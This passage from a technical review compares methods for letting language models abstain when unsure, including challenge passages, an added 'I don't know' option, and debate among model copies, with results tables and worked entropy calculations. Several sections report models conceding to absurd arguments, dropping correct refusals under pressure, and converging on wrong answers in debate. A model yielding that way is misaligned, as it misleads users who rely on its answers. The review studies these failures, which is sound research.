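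This has two possible explanations. A challenge may detect shaky understanding that resampling misses, which would make COMPETE a useful addition to self-consistency. Or ChatGPT's training may have made it too agreeable, which seems more likely because many of the arguments it accepted were absurd. The experiment can't settle the matter because it included only problems that ChatGPT had solved, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have abandoned wrong answers more often.

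A debate also adds social pressure, which COMPETE mostly avoids by presenting the passage as information rather than as a user's objection. *Who Flips?* (2026) uses a similar design to study arguments on their own. A model writes an argument for a wrong option, then either the same model or a different one answers the question with that argument in the prompt. The experiment separately varies the argument's length and whether the prompt attributes it to the model itself. This separation matters for COMPETE because a switch caused by a longer passage is not evidence of a weaker answer.

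Models can also stick too firmly to their first answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Making a choice raised the models' confidence in it and made them less likely to change it. Yet they also overweighted advice that disagreed with their choice, relative to advice that agreed.

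COMPETE probably avoids some of the stubbornness, as long as the calls stay separate and the model doesn't see its earlier answer. The excessive weight on opposing advice is harder to avoid, because COMPETE provides only opposing advice.

An answer may survive a challenge even when no evidence supports it. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images, sometimes replacing the image with a blank one. When the prompt claimed that other experts disagreed, the models abandoned nearly all their answers, whether or not the image was real. They kept more answers when the prompt only expressed doubt, but at the first challenge, answers about real images were, if anything, slightly less stable than answers about blank ones. In the few cases where the models correctly declined to answer because the image was blank, they abandoned every refusal under pressure.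 A system that abstains should therefore not let the user talk it into answering within the same conversation.

Whether an answer switches is also a crude measure. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks how the probability of an answer changes over three mild challenges, such as a request to check it again. The researchers use the three challenges in every order, since the order could affect the result. This measure would register a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 even if the answer stayed the same. However, it would also count a rise in confidence as instability, because it includes changes in either direction.

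### Questions that the system should always withhold

Feng and colleagues also tested COMPETE on two sets of questions where the right decision is always to abstain. AmbigQA contains questions with more than one reasonable interpretation. ElectionQA23 contains questions about elections held in 2023, so a model whose training text ended before then could only guess at the results. To build it, they had ChatGPT write multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia summaries of the elections and removed poor questions by hand, leaving 200 for the test.

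COMPETE abstained more than any other method on average across Mistral-7B, Llama 2 and ChatGPT. Feng and colleagues explain that the passages often contradicted the models' answers, which led the models to switch. This makes sense when a question is ambiguous, because a passage about another answer may be correct under another interpretation. For example, if a film has two versions, a passage about the remake can give a true answer that differs from the model's.

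However, a system that withheld every answer would get a perfect score on these tests, as would a model that accepted every passage it read. The results show that COMPETE responds to missing knowledge and ambiguity, but not that it can distinguish questions with these problems from ones the model can answer. ElectionQA23 is also out of date, because current models are trained on text from after 2023 and may well be able to answer its questions.

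Feng and colleagues broke down the ElectionQA23 results for Mistral-7B by continent. The model tended to abstain less on elections in Africa and Asia, where it more often assumed an outcome it couldn't have known. They warn that abstention methods might serve some regions worse than others. The 200 questions averaged only a few dozen per continent, so the exact differences are uncertain. But the pattern is worth checking for in any system used in many countries, because an overall abstention rate wouldn't show it.

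### Adding "I don't know" as an option

A much simpler test changes the options and adds no argument. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) asks a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with "I don't know" inserted at a random position among the options. The system gives the model's answer if it is the same both times and abstains otherwise. The method takes two calls and has no threshold to set.

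They tested four small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B, on 100 questions from each of four sets. CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, and QASC requires combining several facts. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and SuperGPQA contains graduate-level questions. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

On average, the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 40.25% to 20.12%, and reliable accuracy rose from 59.75% to 68.40%. The main measure, composite risk, fell from 40.25% to 29.44%. Composite risk is the share of questions on which the system either gives a wrong answer or withholds a right one, and it equals 1 minus abstain accuracy.

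The published counts also show how often right and wrong answers changed, which is the comparison that the knowledge-conflict and debate experiments lack. Adding up the four models gives these totals:

| Question set | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed | Accuracy before | Reliable accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 24 of 314 (8%) | 32 of 86 (37%) | 79% | 84% |
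| QASC | 25 of 275 (9%) | 41 of 125 (33%) | 69% | 75% |
| MMLU-Pro | 38 of 216 (18%) | 101 of 184 (55%) | 54% | 68% |
| SuperGPQA | 62 of 151 (41%) | 148 of 249 (59%) | 38% | 47% |
| All | 149 of 956 (16%) | 322 of 644 (50%) | 60% | 71% |

Wrong answers changed about three times as often as right ones, so a change is some evidence that an answer is wrong. But checking for a change still missed half of the wrong answers. On SuperGPQA, the set where composite risk fell most, the system withheld 41% of the correct answers, and more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

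The models chose "I don't know" in only 32 of the 471 cases where the answer changed, and in the rest they moved to another ordinary option. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, found that larger and newer models also rarely abstained. They added an "ABSTAIN" option to 2,501 clinical judgment questions and had the models answer directly, without reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B chose the option 2.3% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered was only 1.3 percentage points above its original accuracy on all of them. Gemma4-31B-IT chose it 4.2% of the time and gained 0.6 points. Adding an option to abstain helps little by itself, and most of the benefit of Second Guess comes from comparing the two answers.

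*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) helps explain why the comparison works. It tested four models on the same questions with and without an option to abstain, and compared how they divided probability among the ordinary options. When a model abstained, the answer it had originally favored was less likely to still rank first among those options. So adding an option seems to change how a model ranks the others mainly when its confidence is low, even if it doesn't choose the added option.

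Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also compared Second Guess with asking a model whether its answer was correct. They report a composite risk of 32.56% for this self-evaluation, but they appear to have left out the correct answers that it withheld. For example, Llama-3.1-8B originally had 80 correct answers on CommonsenseQA. After self-evaluation, the system gave 58 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, and the reported risk is 9%. Their definition of composite risk also counts the 22 correct answers that were withheld, so the risk should be about 31%. They therefore probably understate the advantage of Second Guess over self-evaluation.

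It is less clear how much the method would help a strong model. Models with higher original accuracy improved less, and the fitted trend line reaches zero improvement at about 83% accuracy. Qwen3-4B, which started at 86% on CommonsenseQA, showed no improvement in composite risk. The tested models also had fewer than 10 billion parameters and wrote out no reasoning, so the results may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

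### What the passage and the extra option each test

COMPETE tests whether a model keeps its answer when a passage claims that something else is true. Second Guess adds an "I don't know" option, which makes no claim about the subject, so a switch can't result from accepting a false claim, the main alternative explanation for a switch in COMPETE. However, the option also can't supply a fact or interpretation that the model missed, as a good passage can. On the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, for example, a passage can describe the other reading, while "I don't know" doesn't indicate that there is one.

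Adding an option also changes the question's layout, which is a confounding factor. An option inserted anywhere but at the end changes the letters of those after it, and models are sensitive to such changes. In Du and colleagues' tests on 15 medical question sets, reordering the options without adding any changed 10.3% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers and 6.3% of Gemma4-31B-IT's. Changing only the labels changed 5.1% and 3.5%, respectively. The small models in Second Guess chose "I don't know" so rarely that the new option may affect answers more by moving the other options than by its meaning.

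*Second Guess* doesn't include a version of its method that only reorders the options. If that version separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, the method would be a low-compute form of self-consistency that varies the prompt instead of the random draw. It would be just as useful to an operator, but it would have little to do with whether the model can detect gaps in its own knowledge. It would also apply only to multiple-choice questions, whereas COMPETE can challenge any answer for which a model can generate an alternative.

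COMPETE is also sensitive to presentation. Its abstain accuracy fell from 0.640 to between 0.577 and 0.623 in the same rewording test that Feng and colleagues ran on COOPERATE-self. An operator could measure this sensitivity for either method by running it on questions with known answers and counting separately how many right answers and how many wrong answers change. Those counts will differ between models and subjects, as the gap between CommonsenseQA and SuperGPQA shows.

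## Asking related questions and letting the copies compare answers

COMPETE and Second Guess both repeat the original question and change what comes with it. A check can instead ask several different questions that depend on the same fact. If the answers imply conflicting versions of that fact, at least one answer is wrong.

### Why the wording can decide the answer

*Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Yu Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024. (Yu Feng is not the Shangbin Feng who led the work on COOPERATE and COMPETE.) Asked which film marked Brad Pitt's debut as the primary protagonist, the model answered *Thelma & Louise*. But when asked how the film with his first leading role had influenced Gothic horror, it correctly named *The Dark Side of the Sun*.

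A model computes its probabilities from the whole prompt, so any word can shift them. Feng, Htut and colleagues describe the probability of an answer under a particular wording as the model's underlying belief plus a bias specific to that wording. Suppose the underlying probability of the right answer is 0.7, but one wording has a bias of −0.6, so the model gives the right answer only one time in ten. If the remaining probability is all on one wrong answer, that answer will appear in about nine of every ten samples and will score as reliable under self-consistency. The "underlying belief" is an idealization, because a model can only be asked a question in some particular wording.

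A related question can introduce an error as well as expose one. One analysis covered 45 cases in which a copy of the model first answered wrongly, although all the copies later agreed on the right answer. In 42% of them, the new question used very different words from the original. In another 22%, a wrong answer was better known than the right one. For example, Cristiano Ronaldo is more famous than Ali Daei, the first footballer to score 100 international goals. In 20%, the added context was more closely linked to a wrong answer than to the right one. A question about Shanghai's city flower that mentioned the Yangtze River Delta led Claude 3 Sonnet to name the white peony, which is native to the area, instead of the magnolia.

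Across five question sets, 19.1% of the copies' first answers were wrong even when all the copies eventually agreed on the right answer. Feng, Htut and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the model knew the fact all along. That's plausible for most of these questions, but some copies may have adopted an answer that happened to be right.

### How DiverseAgentEntropy works

Their method, DiverseAgentEntropy, uses several copies of one model. Each copy is just a separate conversation that starts from a different question:

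1. The model lists up to five angles on the original question, such as cultural influence or education policy, and writes five questions for each angle. Each must require the original fact without giving it away. The model also rewords the original question.
2. The system picks five questions, usually the original, one rewording and three from different angles, and gives each to a separate copy.
3. A further call extracts the answer to the original question from each reply.
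4. Each copy reads the question and answer of one other copy that disagrees with it, then answers the original question itself. It meets a new partner each round where possible.
5. The exchange stops when all the copies agree, when every copy has kept its answer for two rounds in a row, or when it reaches a set number of rounds.
6. The system computes the entropy of the final answers, giving less weight to copies that changed often. It abstains if the entropy is above a threshold or if the leading answer is "I don't know".

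One copy answered the original Shanghai question, and another answered "Which bloom is honored as the city flower of Shanghai?" The other three got questions about the flower's role in conservation, in tourism marketing and in the city's links to the Yangtze River Delta.

The exchange prompt tells a copy that the other answer came from the same model in "another api call" and asks the copy for its actual answer. It also tells the copy not to change its own answer unless it thinks that answer is absolutely wrong. This instruction is meant to limit the agreeableness that made ChatGPT concede so often in debates.

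### Weights, entropy and a worked case

Let R be the number of rounds and r the number of rounds in which a given copy changed its answer. The weight of copy j is

w(j) = (R − r(j) + 1) / Σ (R − r(k) + 1),

where the sum runs over all the copies k. The added 1 ensures that a copy that changes every round still counts a little. The probability P(z) of an answer z is the total weight of the copies that end on z, and the uncertainty score is −Σ P(z) ln P(z).

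Suppose five copies go through four rounds and end as follows:

| Copy | Changes | R − r + 1 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | X |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | X |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | X |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | Y |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Y |

The numbers in the third column add up to 21, so X has 15/21 of the weight, or 0.714, and Y has 6/21, or 0.286. The entropy is 0.598 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). This is below the stricter of the paper's two thresholds, 0.673, which is the entropy of an unweighted 3–2 split, so the system answers X.

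The weights can change this decision. If the three copies that chose X had changed their answers 0, 1 and 3 times and the two that chose Y had never changed theirs, X would have only 11/21 of the weight. The entropy would be 0.692, and the system would abstain although the vote was still 3–2. With the looser threshold of 0.950, the entropy of an unweighted 3–1–1 split, the system would answer in both cases.

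### Results with and without exchange

Feng, Htut and colleagues tested the method on 3,280 questions with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Its AUROC was 0.833 on Claude and 0.713 on Llama, compared with 0.792 and 0.694 for semantic entropy. These overall figures depend heavily on FalseQA, whose questions contain false assumptions and made up 57% of the total. On that set, both methods scored 0.673 on Llama. The clearest gain was on FreshQA, a set of general factual questions, where AUROC on Claude rose from 0.694 to 0.836. On the misconception questions in TruthfulQA, the method reached only 0.624 on Claude and 0.592 on Llama.

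The table compares the resulting decisions to answer or abstain. Each cell gives coverage, then reliable accuracy.

| Method | Calls per question | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, five samples | 6 | 87.1%, 82.3% | 96.5%, 79.4% |
| Five rewordings | 7 | 85.1%, 81.5% | 91.6%, 81.8% |
| Five related questions, no exchange | 13 | 65.8%, 85.8% | 87.9%, 81.1% |
| With exchange, looser threshold | 25 | 85.8%, 85.2% | 94.5%, 82.6% |
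| With exchange, stricter threshold | 25 | 78.4%, 88.3% | 91.6%, 84.1% |

Rewording alone helped little. On Claude, it lowered coverage and reliable accuracy compared with self-consistency. On Llama, it had the same coverage as the stricter version with exchange but was 2.3 percentage points less accurate. Related questions without exchange made Claude withhold about a third of its answers. Adding exchange restored many of those answers and raised reliable accuracy.

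But this doesn't show that the gain came from reading another copy's answer. Without exchange, the system has to extract an answer to the original question from a reply about a related topic, such as tourism marketing. During exchange, a copy that encounters a different answer also answers the original question directly, so some of the gain may come from asking again. A fairer control would have each copy answer its related question and then the original one, without seeing any other copy's answer.

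DiverseAgentEntropy also uses more calls than the self-consistency baseline, about 25 (the steps listed in the paper add up to 27) compared with only five samples. The paper doesn't test a vote over 25 samples.

Feng, Htut and colleagues report that letting the copies exchange answers repaired 18.0% of initially wrong answers on Claude and damaged 2.5% of initially right ones. On Llama, it repaired 27.0% and damaged 8.9%. The repair rates are conservative because an answer counted as repaired only if at least three copies started out wrong and all five ended up right. An answer counted as damaged if it went from at least three right copies to at least three wrong ones.

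However, there were more right answers to damage than wrong ones to repair, especially on Llama. Given the accuracy on each question set without exchange, exchange repaired roughly 85 answers per 1,000 questions on Llama and damaged about 65. On Claude, it repaired about 75 and damaged 13. So exchange was clearly worthwhile on Claude, but much less so on Llama.

The method also needs to work on questions the model can't answer. Feng, Htut and colleagues tested 50 questions that contained false assumptions and that the models definitely couldn't answer. The copies settled on "I don't know" in 54% of cases and kept disagreeing in 36%. In the other five cases (10%), they converged on a wrong answer. Entropy is then zero, so the wrong answer gets the best possible score. With only 50 questions, the true rate of convergence on a wrong answer could plausibly be from 3% to 22%.

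False assumptions in the original question may be especially hard for this method to catch. The prompt that generates related questions requires each one to include the exact content of the original, so a false assumption can carry over into every copy's question.

Both models are now old. On newer ones, the baseline from plain resampling varies a lot by model. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, computed the entropy of five sampled answers to each of 130 prompts and found an AUROC of 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.643 for GPT-4o. Their prompts were mostly math problems, multiple-choice questions and formatting tasks, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for DiverseAgentEntropy.

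### The assumption behind the convergence theorem

Feng, Htut and colleagues also prove that if the model knows the answer, the weighted distribution of the copies' answers converges to the model's underlying belief as the numbers of questions and rounds grow without limit.

Let D(r) be the expected KL divergence after round r of exchange, which measures how far a copy's distribution of answers is from the underlying belief. The proof assumes that D falls in every round except for a limited number of bad ones. Because a quantity can keep falling without ever reaching zero, the proof also assumes that each good round shrinks D by a constant factor, so D(r + 1) = e^(−λ) D(r), with λ above zero. If λ were 0.5, four good rounds would leave about 14% of the original divergence.

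Convergence follows almost immediately from the assumption that exchange moves the copies towards the right belief. To check whether real models behave this way, Feng, Htut and colleagues tracked 45 examples over four rounds and found that 89% moved consistently towards the right distribution. But they drew these examples only from cases in which all the copies ended on the right answer, so the sample could not include cases where exchange led copies to a wrong answer.

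The theorem also covers only questions whose answers the model knows, and an operator can't tell in advance which those are.

### Debate among copies compared with a vote

DiverseAgentEntropy is a restrained form of debate. In a debate, copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and revise their own. A vote usually decides the final answer. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design with three copies of GPT-3.5. The copies solved 81.8% of simple arithmetic problems when they debated, compared with 69.0% when they only voted. On grade-school math problems, they scored 85.0% with debate and 81.0% with only a vote, a difference within the margin of error on 100 problems.

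Debate also beat a single copy on factual tasks, but Du, Li and colleagues didn't compare it with a vote on those tasks, saying the answers were hard to match. But one of the tasks was MMLU, which is multiple-choice, so a vote only involves counting letters. They also noticed that copies were very hard to persuade when they had all started with the same answer, and suggested using "ease of persuasion" as a measure of confidence. The weights in DiverseAgentEntropy are one way to do that.

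Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) later compared debate with voting more systematically in *Debate or Vote*. They ran five copies of a model on seven question sets and tried three forms of debate with different numbers of rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best average for debate was 73.8%, compared with 76.9% for a simple vote and 72.1% for a single copy. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best average for debate was 69.9%, compared with 72.4% for a vote and 62.0% for a single copy.

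Much of the vote's lead over debate on Qwen comes from math. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and the best form of debate scored 84%. But several forms of debate beat the vote by one or two points on professional medicine questions, and the best form beat it by almost three points on everyday-knowledge questions. Both sets are closer than math to the factual questions that DiverseAgentEntropy targets, so the results don't rule out a small benefit from exchanging answers on factual questions.

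Choi and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. They represent a copy's belief as a count for each possible answer, and the copy gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. When the copy reads the others' answers, it adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears. Suppose a copy has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It then reads five answers, each with a 0.6 chance of being right. On average, this adds 3 to the right count and 2 to the wrong one, so the counts become 6 and 4 and the belief in the right answer stays at 0.6.

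In this model, belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning its expected value after the next round equals its current value. A particular debate may raise or lower that belief, but the average change is zero. The result requires that the answers a copy reads come from copies whose average belief matches its own, which holds for identical copies that all read each other.

Voting can help even when the individual copies don't become more accurate. If five copies each have an independent 60% chance of choosing the correct answer from two options, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If debate first makes all five agree without making any of them more accurate, the vote is right only 60% of the time.

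Like the theorem by Feng, Htut and colleagues, this one depends on its assumptions. It treats each answer as one vote and ignores the argument for it. If sound reasoning persuades copies more often than faulty reasoning does, the copies' beliefs should drift towards the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents this result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues, which models debate as inference about a hidden concept and gives conditions under which debate beats a vote. Only experiments can show which description fits a given model and task.

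### Tests from 2026

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared three copies debating over three rounds with a vote among nine independent samples, so that both methods generated nine answers. These are the averages for 23 open models:

| Task | One copy | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Grade-school math | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
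| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Everyday knowledge | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the difference on everyday knowledge was statistically significant, and it favored the vote. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because each copy has to read what the others wrote. In a separate test with teams of different models, nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. Some debate transcripts had exceeded the software's text limit without any warning. Debate scored 1.8 points below voting before this was fixed and tied with it afterward, so the same fault may have affected some earlier negative results.

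The strongest recent evidence for exchange comes from questions on which the copies disagree. *SVR-MAD* (Jiang, Shahout and colleagues, 2026) ran six copies of gpt-oss-120b or DeepSeek-V3.1 and removed every question on which all six gave the same answer. On olympiad-style math problems, its method raised accuracy from 36.7% with a vote to 42.8% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 31.8% to 41.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The method used 1.8 times as many tokens as the vote for gpt-oss-120b and 4.5 times as many for DeepSeek-V3.1, so a vote with the same budget could have drawn many more samples. Still, the gains suggest that exchange is more useful on disputed questions than on average, which supports DiverseAgentEntropy's decision to pair only copies that disagree.

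Jiang and colleagues also tested whether copies that keep their answers are more reliable. A copy's survival rate is the number of exchanges in which it kept its answer minus the number in which it changed, divided by the total. On questions that only one of the six copies had initially answered correctly, the copy with the highest survival rate was right 47–49% of the time, compared with 17% for a random pick. This supports giving less weight to copies that change often. But the test included only questions that at least one copy got right, so it doesn't measure how often a wrong answer survives when every copy starts out wrong, which matters more for abstention.

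### When exchange removes useful disagreement

Debate can make abstention worse without changing accuracy, because a system that abstains when models disagree loses its warning once they agree on a wrong answer. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models judged whether pieces of code were correct, first independently and then after reading each other's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 pieces for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. At least one model dissented on about two-thirds of the panel's errors before the exchange, but on none by the third round.

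Shu also ran a version in which each model reconsidered its verdict without seeing the others' verdicts. This alone reproduced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity, and showing the models each other's verdicts without the reasons reproduced 91.5%. Most of the rise therefore occurred without any exchange of reasons, which makes it more likely that some of the benefit in DiverseAgentEntropy also comes from asking again.

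The panel consisted of seven different models, but copies of one model can behave similarly. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared ten copies that debated with ten that revised their answers alone. On hard MMLU questions, the debating copies of Qwen2.5-7B had higher agreement than those revising alone (90.1% against 81.7%) but lower accuracy (60.7% against 66.7%). The most extreme result came from Ministral-3-8B on math problems with unusually large numbers. After reading the others' answers, its copies abandoned a right answer 70.0% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 10.7% of the time.

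DiverseAgentEntropy partly protects against copies adopting a wrong majority answer. Copies meet one at a time, so none of them faces a majority. Feng, Htut and colleagues found that this worked better than group discussion. Half of the 30 group failures they examined for each model involved copies following a wrong majority.

The weights don't protect against false agreement, however. If all five copies end on the same answer, that answer gets all the weight and the entropy is zero, no matter how often the copies changed their answers. A question that all five copies answered the same way from the start therefore gets the same score as one where four copies switched to the fifth's answer. An operator could tell these cases apart by also computing the entropy of the first answers, before any exchange. Shu similarly recommends running any outside check before the models see each other's verdicts.

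The copies' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether their answers are right. In a debate experiment from *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.535 before an exchange and only 0.606 after it. Answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, less often than answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7.

Combining the confidence of several copies can also overstate how reliable their answer is. If two independent sources each have an 80% chance of being right and they agree on a yes-or-no question, the combined probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. This figure is too high for two copies that have read each other's reasoning, because they are not independent. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) corrects for this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a discount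 between 0 and 1, set using questions with known answers. With a discount of 0.5, the 94% falls back to 80%, as if the second copy had added nothing. The discount doesn't change which answers rank as most reliable, so it can't improve AUROC, but it made the reported probabilities considerably more accurate.

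## How the checks compare with simpler methods

Expert reviews and challenge passages take more work than asking a model how sure it is, so they are only worth using if they lead to better decisions. Feng and colleagues tested this in their 2024 paper on three models that are now obsolete, Mistral-7B, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 (which they call ChatGPT), so the scores are only of historical interest. But they included 11 simpler methods, many more than the newer tests of COOPERATE and COMPETE, and readers can use their table to work out several things that the paper leaves out.

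### The 2024 experiment

The models answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,007 from Knowledge Crosswords (filling gaps in a small network of facts), 1,000 from HellaSwag (finding a plausible continuation of an everyday situation) and 200 from Propaganda (identifying the persuasion technique in a long news article).

The 11 simpler methods fall into four groups:

- **Calibration:** abstain if the answer's token probability is too low, do the same after rescaling the probabilities, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number.
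- **Training:** train a classifier on the model's internal activations, train a separate small model to judge answers, or fine-tune the model itself to say when it lacks the knowledge.
- **Prompting:** ask the model whether its answer is true (self-reflection), ask whether it needs more information, or have it answer without seeing the options and check whether its answer is among them.
- **Consistency:** add a "none of the above" option, or apply the self-consistency threshold to five samples.

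Unlike COOPERATE and COMPETE, seven of these methods need held-out questions with known answers, and the tuning doesn't always work on other questions or models. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one question set and tested it on another, or transferred the training from one model to another, abstain accuracy fell by as much as 33.8%.

### What "best in 9 of 12 settings" means

The paper reports that its methods beat the strongest simpler method in nine of 12 settings (three models, each tested on four question sets). A setting counts as a win if any one of COOPERATE-self, COOPERATE-others (which uses different models as reviewers) or COMPETE had the highest reliable accuracy. Individually, COMPETE beat every simpler method in seven settings, COOPERATE-self in five and COOPERATE-others in two. Four of COOPERATE-self's five wins were on GPT-3.5, and on MMLU it won by 0.841 to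 0.840.

Reliable accuracy also favors methods that rarely answer. On abstain accuracy, the best of the three variants wins in only six settings.

Feng and colleagues also report an average improvement of 10.1% in reliable accuracy. Averaging the relative gains over only the nine settings where their methods won gives the same figure. Including the three losses lowers the average to about 1%, although one of those losses was to a stated-confidence method that answered only about 4% of questions. The abstract's gain of "up to 19.3%" in abstain accuracy is also relative. It matches the result for COOPERATE-others with Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where the score rose from 0.590 to 0.704.

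The table's entry for COOPERATE-others with GPT-3.5 on Propaganda is probably wrong. Propaganda has 200 test questions, so any share of all the questions should be a multiple of 0.005, but the table gives an effective reliability of 0.321 and an abstain accuracy of 0.647. This entry accounts for the largest of the nine gains. The setting still counts as a win without it, because COOPERATE-self also beat the best simpler method there.

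### How many questions each method answered

The table doesn't include coverage, but two of its columns are enough to calculate it. Let R be reliable accuracy and E be effective reliability. The system answers a share c of all questions and gets cR of them right and c(1 − R) wrong. Effective reliability is the difference between these, so E = c(2R − 1) and

c = E / (2R − 1).

For COMPETE with GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this is 0.306/0.894, or 34%. The formula becomes unreliable when R is close to 0.5, because a small rounding error in either figure then changes the result a lot.

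The table below gives calculated coverage, then published reliable accuracy, for MMLU.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency threshold | 67%, 0.604 | 67%, 0.684 | 80%, 0.766 |
| Fine-tuning to abstain | 47%, 0.709 | 44%, 0.745 | 62%, 0.840 |
| COOPERATE-self | 42%, 0.571 | 65%, 0.615 | 64%, 0.841 |
| COMPETE | 30%, 0.735 | 26%, 0.782 | 34%, 0.947 |

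COMPETE had the highest reliable accuracy on all three models but answered the fewest questions. On Knowledge Crosswords, its reliable accuracy with GPT-3.5 was 0.875, but it answered only about 4.5% of the questions. That is roughly 45 answers, too few for a precise estimate, and the true figure is probably between 0.75 and 0.94.

COOPERATE-self was a worse choice than self-consistency on both models. With Llama 2, the comparison is fairly direct because both methods answered about two-thirds of MMLU, and self-consistency was seven points more accurate. With Mistral-7B, self-consistency answered many more questions and was still more accurate.

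COOPERATE-self did better with GPT-3.5. Self-reflection answered 67% of the questions with a reliable accuracy of 0.752, while COOPERATE-self answered 64% with 0.841. This is good evidence that the reviews helped, since both methods ask the same model to judge its own answer. Fine-tuning did equally well when answering about the same share of questions, but it needed labeled questions and access to training. Feng and colleagues suggest that COOPERATE needs a strong model because it has several steps, and these figures fit that explanation.

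### Compared with never abstaining

The table also leaves out the model's ordinary accuracy, which is the abstain accuracy of a system that never abstains. Readers can calculate it by subtracting abstain accuracy from 1 and adding effective reliability. In terms of the four outcomes, 1 minus abstain accuracy is (B + C)/N. Adding (A − C)/N gives (A + B)/N, the share of proposed answers that were correct.

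For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a system with no check would have an abstain accuracy of about 0.70. The 13 methods in the table give values from 0.674 to 0.710 for this baseline, presumably because some methods prompt for the answer differently. Abstain accuracy was 0.743 for self-consistency, 0.726 for COOPERATE-self and only 0.602 for COMPETE, so by this measure COMPETE did worse than having no check.

The next table shows why, using calculated outcomes per 1,000 questions, rounded to the nearest ten.

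| Method | Right, given | Wrong, given | Right, withheld | Wrong, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 700 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-consistency | 610 | 190 | 70 | 130 |
| COOPERATE-self | 540 | 100 | 170 | 190 |
| COMPETE | 320 | 20 | 380 | 280 |

COMPETE stopped nearly all the wrong answers but also withheld more than half of the right ones. If each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, COOPERATE-self scores 0.436, self-consistency 0.424, never abstaining about 0.40 and COMPETE 0.306. COMPETE overtakes COOPERATE-self once a wrong answer does about 2.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which could easily be true in medicine or law. But if errors are that harmful, an operator would also raise the threshold for self-consistency, and the table doesn't show how well it would then do.

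The same problem affects the paper's most impressive result. On Knowledge Crosswords questions that take three steps, Feng and colleagues applied each method with GPT-3.5 to every step separately. The final error rate was 2.8% for COMPETE and 4.6% for COOPERATE-self, compared with 25.6% for self-consistency and 38.9% for stated confidence. They don't report coverage for this test. Since COMPETE answered so few Knowledge Crosswords questions overall, much of its low error rate may come from rarely answering.

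An experiment with retrieved documents has a similar weakness, because it compares a system that can decline to answer with two that answer every question. Mistral-7B answered 50.1% of MMLU questions wrongly by itself and 41.9% wrongly with a retrieved document. The error rate fell to 18.2% when COMPETE decided first whether to retrieve a document and then whether to answer, but part of that drop comes from answering fewer questions.

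### Tests on four newer models

In 2026, Gourabathina and colleagues also compared COOPERATE and COMPETE with token probability, stated confidence and self-reflection. Each test used one model in every role. The models were Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and a Qwen 32B model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model.

Six of the nine question sets contain only answerable questions: the four sets from 2024, GSM-MC (grade-school math with multiple-choice answers), and a set about popular misconceptions. The other three also contain unanswerable questions. UMWP includes math problems with missing information, QuAIL includes reading-comprehension questions whose answers aren't in the passage, and BBQ includes questions that invite a stereotype when the text leaves out who did what. Each set had up to 3,500 questions, and the researchers ran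 every combination three times.

The table gives abstain accuracy averaged over the nine sets. The last row describes their own method.

| Method | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-trained Qwen | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.484 | 0.538 | 0.603 | 0.606 |
| Stated confidence | 0.491 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.587 |
| Self-reflection | 0.506 | 0.560 | 0.591 | 0.563 |
| COOPERATE | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.604 | 0.611 |
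| COMPETE | 0.519 | 0.624 | 0.515 | 0.648 |
| Trace Inversion | 0.707 | 0.739 | 0.733 | 0.751 |

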